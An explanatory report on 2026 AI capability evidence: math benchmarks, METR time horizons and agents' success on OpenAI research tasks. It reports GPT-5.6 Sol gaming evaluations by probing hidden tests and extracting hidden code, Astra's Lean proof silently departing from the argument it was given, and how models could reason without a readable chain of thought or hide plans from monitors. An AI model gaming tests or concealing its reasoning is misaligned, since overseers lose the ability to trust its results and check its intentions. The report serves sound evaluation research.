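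On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a new version of the test, with 12 Tier 4 problems corrected and 7 removed, according to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch had scored the earlier models on 48 problems, so 41 remained. In September OpenAI claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had scored 98%, which amounts to missing one problem. QbitAI gives the score as 97.6%, and reports that Astra later solved the last problem that no model had solved and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

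The 5% and the 98% therefore come from different tests. Flawed problems may have held down the older scores, but they cannot explain most of the rise. Even if GPT-5.4 Pro had failed all 12 corrected problems only because of their flaws, its score on the new set would have been about 70%.

OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the old version. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. The sample is small, but there is no sign that access inflated that model's score.

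A benchmark of this kind tests whether a model can reach an answer that somebody already knows, which is easier than open research. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom asked five AI systems to solve 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, with proofs that a computer could check. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two of the 68 (3%).

Systems can also fail in ways that are hard to spot. In an earlier round of First Proof, a test on research problems, models solved perhaps eight problems between them but also wrote thousands of pages of "garbage", the mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The models might make one crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or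 seven of ten questions right in the second round, in June 2026.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by the same unreleased model as the Navier–Stokes proof. The company had tried the model on roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The 372 problems are about 9% of those tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

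These results seem to have needed far less computation than the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average one took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, considers that claim unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

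Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error. The error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more. Other parts of the release have similar dependencies. One paper claims that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain type, whether it has a solution in fractions. This would be a major result if correct, but Leech and colleagues note that it relies on two other new results from the release that nobody had confirmed.

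The best protection against such errors is Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. One of the best-supported claims concerns the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, and someone outside OpenAI has rerun the check. In most other cases, as of 10 October, nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed that the Lean statement matched the original problem.

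Even a valid Lean proof can leave the written argument unsupported. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave Astra a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a false proof based on the factors (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked it to put that argument into Lean. Astra returned a valid Lean proof, but it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead of the ones in the argument it was given.

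The team found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. In one place, the paper claims a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean code assumes five and so proves something weaker. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman points out in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that the result concerns a fluid under a specially designed outside force, a case he considers far more questionable than the one without such a force.

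Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the 722 manuscripts to be correct or fixable, and some to contain possibly serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Most of the manuscripts have no Lean proof, and those worried him most. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model had failed to solve. The release is strong evidence that a model can sustain long arguments when a computer checks the steps. It is unclear how often it does so without that check.

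### What Astra can do without writing its reasoning down

A chain of thought is useful to an overseer only if the important reasoning appears in it. One group of researchers therefore tried to estimate how much Astra can do without one. They tested it on 37 benchmarks without letting it reason in writing, and 31 of these allowed only a one-token answer. They then fitted a curve, using estimates of how long each problem takes a person, to find the problem length at which Astra succeeds half the time. This is a version of the time horizon that researchers use for AI agents.

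The curve fitted badly because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks and the suite had too few long problems to show where it begins to fail. On the one-token tasks, the raw calculation gave 2.5 hours, with an uncertainty range that started at 13 minutes and had no upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every one. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of eight minutes to an hour. They judged 15 to 40 minutes most likely. An earlier estimate for GPT-5.5, which used no imaginary benchmarks, was three minutes.

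The result depends heavily on the assumed failures. With three imaginary benchmarks instead of ten, the estimate rises to 39 minutes and the range extends to nearly five hours. One critic thought Astra might well succeed on more than half of real problems that take people two to four hours. Performance also varies so much between subjects that a single figure may mean little. If the required success rate is 80%, the estimate drops to a minute or two. The comparison between models is more reliable, since Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored almost 20 percentage points higher on average across the whole suite.

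The researchers also added a string of 500 counting numbers to each prompt. The numbers gave no information about the problem, but Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 points. A model can evidently use extra text to do computation that does not appear in the text.

### Two reasons to call reasoning a risk

Better reasoning is a concern partly because it strengthens every other ability. Making fewer errors per step helps with a long proof, a software project or a break-in. The evidence from mathematics probably applies best to work that gives quick feedback, as code does when it runs or crashes. It is weaker evidence about plans that depend on persuading people or waiting months for results.

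The other reason is that a model's reasoning may become unreadable to the people who supervise it. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not reward clear writing. DeepSeek found that R1-Zero's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. When the company added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly, so a developer under pressure to compete may be tempted to accept less readable reasoning.

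Liu reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who told senators in September that some reasoning was already unreadable, said developers could train other models to interpret it but called that "a very brittle solution". He urged companies to preserve people's ability to inspect how models reason. OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Overseers would want to read the reasoning to test that claim, though if it is right, an unreadable chain of thought would hide less that matters.

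A model could also write clear English but leave out the important part of its reasoning. Twenty minutes' worth of unwritten thought is probably too little to plan a long deception, though an agent could do that much thinking again at every turn. It would then have to reconstruct its plan each time from the text it can read, or hide the plan in that text.

Two of the 37 benchmarks give an idea of what overseers could lose without access to a model's chain of thought. In both, a model tries to spot sabotage by another agent. The first benchmark includes that agent's chain of thought and actions, while the second includes only the actions. With false alarms held to 1.5%, Astra caught 99% of sabotage cases on the first and 54% on the second.

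## Measuring how long a task AI agents can complete

In March 2025, METR, the nonprofit whose president testified to the Senate in September, introduced a method for measuring AI agents. The estimates of what Astra can do without a chain of thought adapt this method. It converts an agent's test results into a time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work. METR's chart of these horizons is well known far beyond AI research. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit the chart with helping to start the campaign to slow AI, whose supporters include Senator Bernie Sanders.

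### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR begins with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to work that takes a person more than eight hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

Next, METR finds out how long the tasks take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. People typically make about four attempts at each task. METR leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people took one hour and four hours, for example, the geometric mean would be two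 hours. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded.

METR then connects an AI model to a harness and runs it six times on each task. Staff review any runs in which the agent may have cheated and check that the model's text budget was large enough to finish the task.

To summarise the results, METR fits a curve. It uses the standard formula for a capability, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty:

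P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), with the same σ as before.

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithm, only ratios of length matter, so going from one hour to two reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from eight hours to sixteen. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve predicts an 80% chance of success.

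METR repeats this for many AI models and plots their horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. The slope of the best-fitting straight line gives the horizon's doubling time. METR does not use release dates to fit the individual curves, so it did not build exponential growth into the method.

### What a 12-hour horizon means

METR estimated in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to the journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. This means that the agent is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take human experts about 12 hours, not that it can run unattended for that long.

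The 12 hours are the time a skilled person would need. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and look up fewer things. An agent might therefore finish a 12-hour task in two or three hours. Running time is also a poor measure of the horizon. Claude Code's command for starting an agent every five minutes can keep going for days, but each job might take a person ten minutes.

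METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes another fault.

The people METR timed also had little background knowledge for each task. METR compares them to new employees or freelancers, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time. The horizon also doesn't apply to other kinds of work, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several factors of ten.

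### A worked example from December 2025

In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, using an older suite of 170 tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, so these two figures determine the whole curve.

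At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. The 50% horizon, 289 minutes, is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, which is 3.42 doublings. So β = 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling. A two-hour task is 1.27 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, which gives

P(success) = σ(0.41 × 1.27) ≈ 63%.

The same curve gives an absurd 99% horizon of about seven seconds, reached by halving 289 minutes 11.3 times. That is far outside the range where METR has useful data, so the figure depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR does not publish 99% horizons. It would need many more very short tasks to measure one, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

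In a January note, METR (2026) explained that the 50% and 80% horizons are not fully independent, because the fitted curve has only two parameters, too few to fit its top and bottom separately. If an agent gets better at very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the agent has not got worse at any task. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as for older models and concluded that the model is mainly stronger on longer tasks, but some of that pattern may come from the way the curve is fitted.

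The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler rule, in which an agent is equally likely to fail during each minute of a task, with minutes counted in human time. Success then declines like a radioactive substance:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

This is the formula for compounding errors, P = p^n, with minutes instead of steps. It has only one parameter per agent, so the 50% horizon, h, determines the 80% horizon, which is h × log₂(1.25), or about 0.32h. For Opus 4.5, this gives an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times what METR reported.

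The table shows what each formula implies for Opus 4.5, using the December 2025 figures.

| Human time for the task | Success on METR's curve | Success at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 75% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |

Opus 4.5 is an extreme case, but other agents depart from Ord's rule in the same direction. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reports 80% horizons about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate would make them nearly a third as long.

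A likely reason is that tasks of equal length are not equally hard for an AI. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A constant failure rate within each task could still be right. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is 20 minutes on 30% of tasks and 10 hours on the other 70%, with a constant failure rate in each group. Its overall success rate would be 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes, just as METR reported for Opus 4.5. The December figures are therefore evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks, but they don't refute Ord's idea that failures build up steadily within a task.

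*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), however, compares the two formulas on a collection of mathematical programming problems and finds that they rank AI models in nearly the same order and give horizons of similar size. It also warns that METR's curve describes results conveniently but does not explain how a model's reasoning fails.

### Whether 50% is too low a bar

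The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart based on 50% success "does not address reliable performance". This is a good objection if the question is whether a company can leave an agent in charge of its payroll. The 50% and 80% horizons both appear to be growing at a constant rate, but even an 80% success rate would be too low for paying wages.

This objection is weaker for misuse, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may need to succeed only once. With five independent attempts and a 50% chance each time, the chance of at least one success is 97%. Real attempts are not independent, however. Nguyen and Fithian found that when the same AI repeated the same task, 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. If an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always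 fails on a third and has an even chance on the rest, five attempts raise its chance of at least one success on a task from 50% to 66%, rather than to 97%.

### The update of November 2026

By spring 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best agents. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The technology writer Naam gives the model's 80% horizon as four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

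METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and that AI models did worse on work that requires judgement. Citing The Information's coverage, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. He writes that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which amounts to a tenfold increase per year.

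The working-week figure is rough, and is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline measure. Benjamin Todd of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours reached a similar figure, 30 to 40 hours, by extrapolating from an index that Anthropic uses to track its own models. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although Todd's number is a projection of the earlier trend and not a second measurement.

Older results show how the horizon grew. The first four rows of the table are estimates METR published in January 2026, and the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee. The confidence interval is the range of values METR considers reasonably compatible with its data.

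| AI model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

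From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew about 200-fold in just under three years, doubling every four and a half months. The growth is large even allowing for the uncertainty in both estimates, since the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6 is more than 40 times the top of the range for GPT-4.

Whether growth is speeding up is less clear. METR's original paper estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The January 2026 estimates were 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Progress has probably been faster since 2023 than before, but the new November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the two January estimates, so it is not evidence of a further acceleration this year.

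### Too few long tasks

To estimate an agent's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't. The January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little basis for setting an upper limit on its ability. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy."

Adding tasks makes the estimates more precise. When the suite had 14 tasks of at least eight hours, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times METR's best estimate. With 31 such tasks, it was 2.3 times. In response to the December interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a commenter quoted in the LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* complained that there was not enough data for reliable conclusions.

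But new tasks can also change the estimates. When METR moved to the January suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The move also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131.

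METR also changed its testing software in January, which had smaller effects. On the old set of tasks, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 2 hours 2 minutes with the old software and 2 hours 44 minutes with the new. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old software, which METR attributes partly to differences in the harness.

### Uncertain human times

METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in the January suite and estimated the rest. Errors in these times matter because the scale measures tasks by how long they take humans. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR relied on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its peers to set the times. He concludes that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace workers or threaten humanity.

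*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these errors could matter. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. Recalculating the horizons with the uncertainty included widened their confidence intervals by 14%. METR also ignores people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. Accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were consistently too high or too low by as much as one tester typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

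The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. It is more robust than the horizons because if all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too long by that factor too, and the ratio between an old AI model's horizon and a new one's stays the same.

An error that grows with the length of the task would be a bigger problem. METR may, for instance, have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, who finish sooner than typical ones would. In that case, recent agents' true horizons would be longer, and growth faster, than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. His analysis is a forum post, and AI wrote nearly all of its code, so it deserves less weight until others have checked it. But it suggests that Witkin's complaint about the testers weakens statements like "agents can do a week's work" more than the claim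 that agents are improving quickly.

### The shape of the curve

Even with perfect human times, METR would have to choose a formula for the curve. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). At the current doubling time, a 20% cut equals about five weeks of progress. METR noted that as agents completed more of the suite, its results were becoming more sensitive to such choices.

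Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption in METR's formula, that tasks get harder for AI by the same amount every time their length doubles. Using METR's data on 26 AI models, the two statisticians estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from how often the models solved it. They then related difficulty to how long the tasks take humans with a spline, a smooth curve whose slope can change to fit the data.

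The spline was close to METR's straight line for very short tasks and for long ones, but almost flat between two and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a three-minute one. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the formulas on tasks they had left out when fitting the curves. Their version beat a standard METR-style curve on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o, so the rapid progress METR recorded among such models is weaker evidence than it seemed. The objection applies less to the newest agents, whose horizons lie well above the flat stretch.

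Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential growth. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into minutes, the chart was almost identical to METR's. METR may thus be tracking general ability at software tasks quite well, even where its figures in minutes and hours are misleading. Another flat stretch could exist among the week-long tasks that METR has since added, and Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking for one whenever a benchmark grows to include longer tasks.

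### How to count cheating

An agent can pass a task's tests without doing the work. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and detected more exploitation of the tests than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Sol sometimes submitted unfinished answers to reveal hidden tests, and in another case it extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer.

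METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of five to 40 hours. Leaving the runs out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, an increase that would take more than 16 months if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months.

None of these methods isolates what Sol can do, because its propensity to cheat affects a test meant to measure its capability. Counting a run with cheating as a failure may understate the agent's capability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the run as a success gives the agent credit for work it did not do. Excluding the run can also bias the result, because an agent may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest.

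METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It also judged from other benchmark results, supplied by OpenAI, that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models in software and research. This makes 270 hours very hard to believe as an estimate of what Sol can do without cheating. But someone worried about loss of control might be more concerned by the cheating than by any of the time horizons.

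### Extending the trend

If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from a working week to a working year in about 20 months. METR's data are little help in judging whether this will happen. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* finds that four reasonable formulas for the trend fit the January data about equally well but give very different predictions.

Agents that can complete long tasks in METR's tests also may not complete equally long tasks at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

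## Long tasks and planning in real and unfamiliar settings

METR gives agents clear instructions and scores most of their work automatically. OpenAI's 46% figure comes from everyday work its researchers gave to agents, where requests can be vague and results hard to judge. Everyday work is the better guide to what an agent could do unsupervised over a long project. How the agent succeeds also matters, because it can finish some long tasks with very little planning.

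### Planning and persistence

Planning means choosing later steps in advance and revising them as results come in, whereas persistence means trying until something works. In the calendar example, the agent made a small plan: it tested its function on 1900, 2000 and 2004 because those years would show which part of the leap-year rule was wrong. An agent that was only persistent could have changed the code at random and rerun the tests until they passed, and it might have ended up with a calendar that was right for 2000 and wrong for 2400.

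Now suppose an agent succeeds somewhere within 3,000 attempts. If each attempt has one chance in a thousand of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%.

The success is therefore not evidence of planning. Blind trial and error can go further when feedback is more detailed. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations, and an agent that learns only whether the lock has opened will need about five billion tries on average. If each dial clicks at the right digit, 100 tries are enough. Much software work resembles the lock that clicks, because error messages show roughly where a program failed.

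An investigator would have to read the record of the attempts to distinguish planning from persistence. An agent is revising its plan if it changes its next attempt because of something it has just learned, and persisting if it only moves to the next entry on a list. An even better sign of planning is an early step that becomes useful only later, such as copying a database before a risky change. Many runs will contain both, since an agent can plan a search and then carry it out by brute force.

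Persistence works only when each attempt takes little time or effort and a failure leaves the agent free to try again. Limits on attempts are therefore a good defence against persistence but a poor one against planning. For example, a system that locks an account after three wrong passwords stops an agent that needs three thousand guesses, but it does little against one that has worked out how to get the password.

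### OpenAI's record of its own research

OpenAI estimates that agents working on their own completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March 2026, and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. The table combines rates from OpenAI's summary with others reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and, in Russian, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is using a finished model to produce answers.

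| Kind of work, August to October 2026 | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving models to users | 25% |

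Some rows are broad categories and others are particular jobs, so they may overlap.

OpenAI explained in an earlier report, from September, how it estimates success. An "agentic classifier", presumably an AI agent that examines the records, judged whether the agents had done what researchers asked. Task lengths were also estimates, based on how long a person would need. OpenAI counted only tasks whose real outcome it could find, and it dropped any with an uncertain classification. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company updated its method for the November figures.

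Dropping the uncertain cases could change the measured success rate a lot. If one task in five had an unclear outcome and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. Tasks with unclear outcomes are also likely to be the open-ended ones, where an agent most needs a plan.

The September report also shows that a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. A person who corrects an agent halfway through is doing some of its planning. The November figures include only successes without intervention, so they are more useful for judging how well agents plan on their own.

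Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement. A change in tasks alone could have a large effect. At the rates in the table, the same agent would average 39% if a quarter of its tasks were monitoring and the rest were inference code, and 66% if three quarters were monitoring.

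There is some sign of such a shift. OpenAI reported in September that the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work at the top of the table, grew notably from January to August. But it measured that growth by the amount of text agents produced, not the number of tasks. The shift could also have gone the other way, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder jobs. The increase from 13% to 35% is large enough that better agents probably account for much of it, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

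High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote for OpenAI's researchers, according to the September report. People still decided which ideas to pursue and which results to believe. The success rates therefore mostly measure planning within a task that someone else has chosen.

By October, the average OpenAI researcher had agents running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once. Several agents can try the same task, but repeated attempts by one model tend to succeed or fail together, and someone still has to find out which attempt worked. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, so extra attempts are most useful when the results are easy to check.

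### Naam's nine to sixteen minutes

A manager who wants to hand over a job without checking on it needs much better than a 46% chance of success. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, therefore looks at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time in real work. He puts it at around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Google released its data with its Gemini 4 Argon model and covered only one period, which is not enough to establish a trend.

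OpenAI's own figures imply less than 16 minutes. Naam raised the number to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the tools agents use. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment makes little difference to his overall conclusions. He does not describe the Google figure as adjusted, so the two numbers are a poor basis for ranking the companies.

Naam compares these figures with benchmark-based predictions, using a rule of thumb that every five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, doubles the 80% horizon. The rule predicts horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times their respective real-work figures. Naam estimates that *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in 2025, overestimates real-world task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

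A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the horizon for real work doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's does, it would trail the benchmark by about a year and a half. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth quickly makes up such differences. His case against the forecasts depends on his claim that the gap is widening, which he bases on OpenAI's 80% horizon growing much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

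OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. The table shows METR's formula fitted to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, using the geometric midpoint of each group's range, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as its task length.

| Implied horizon in OpenAI's research work | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon hardly changes, which fits Naam's claim, but the 50% horizon doubles about every five months. The 80% figures are very sensitive to small changes in the data because they come from extending the curve far below two-hour tasks, where the data begin. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes an adjustment and the estimate here does not.

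The best reply to Naam is that whether an agent meets an 80% standard in real work depends partly on the requests it gets. If one request in ten is impossible as written, the agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If one in five is impossible, it must succeed at all the others. Naam adjusts for such requests, but a small error in the adjustment matters much more at 80% than at 50%. And if researchers gave agents harder work as they improved, success rates could stay flat while capability rose.

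Naam is right that a horizon of several hours on a benchmark does not mean a company can leave an agent alone for several hours. His claim that progress in real work is slow has much less support, because his comparison covers four months at one company and the result depends heavily on whether one uses the 50% or the 80% horizon.

### Why agents do worse at work than on benchmarks

OpenAI agrees that there is a gap. Newsroom America reports that the company's models do worse on tasks that employees assign than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about how to interpret this.

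One likely cause is unclear goals. Lee points out that real tasks are often connected to other tasks and other people, that it may not be clear what needs doing, and that goals can change during the work. People may also disagree about whether the finished work was done well. For example, if a researcher asks an agent to remove the errors from a set of results, somebody has to decide whether a strange value is an error or a discovery. An agent that guesses wrong can carry out its plan perfectly and still fail, and trying again will not help unless it learns that the guess was wrong.

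Agents may also lack knowledge that only staff have, such as why a team abandoned an earlier approach or which warning messages are harmless. Such knowledge also affects estimates of task length. METR times skilled people who are new to each project, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are based on its own experts, a task it counts as two hours long might count as 20 hours on METR's scale.

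That could explain much of the gap. Multiplying October's 50% horizon in the table above by ten would raise it from a little over two hours to about 22 hours, which is comparable with the working week in METR's latest results. For the 80% horizon, it would reduce Naam's factor of 33 to about three. But ten is the upper end of the estimate, and it is unclear whose working speed OpenAI's estimates assume.

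The choice of benchmark tasks also affects the results. Witkin quotes METR's list of "systematic differences" between its tasks and real ones. METR can score all its tasks automatically, which limits how open-ended they can be and how much judgment they need. None involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry heavy penalties for mistakes. Developers also train models largely on tasks that a program can check, much like the tasks in benchmarks.

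OpenAI's success rates by kind of work only partly fit this last explanation. Checking whether a training run has started should be fairly easy, yet agents launched runs successfully only 35% of the time, perhaps because knowledge of the company's own systems matters more for that work. Communication is much harder to mark automatically but has a 69% success rate, although the classifier may grade memos more leniently than programs that crash.

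If agents fail because they lack knowledge that a company's staff have, the company can write much of it down and give it to them, which could improve results quickly without a better model. Poor judgment would be harder to fix, because developers have no quick and reliable way to tell a model whether its judgment was good.

### Tests of judgment

Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind in METR's November update. In one, AI models designed new evaluations (tests of AI systems) and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But it also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

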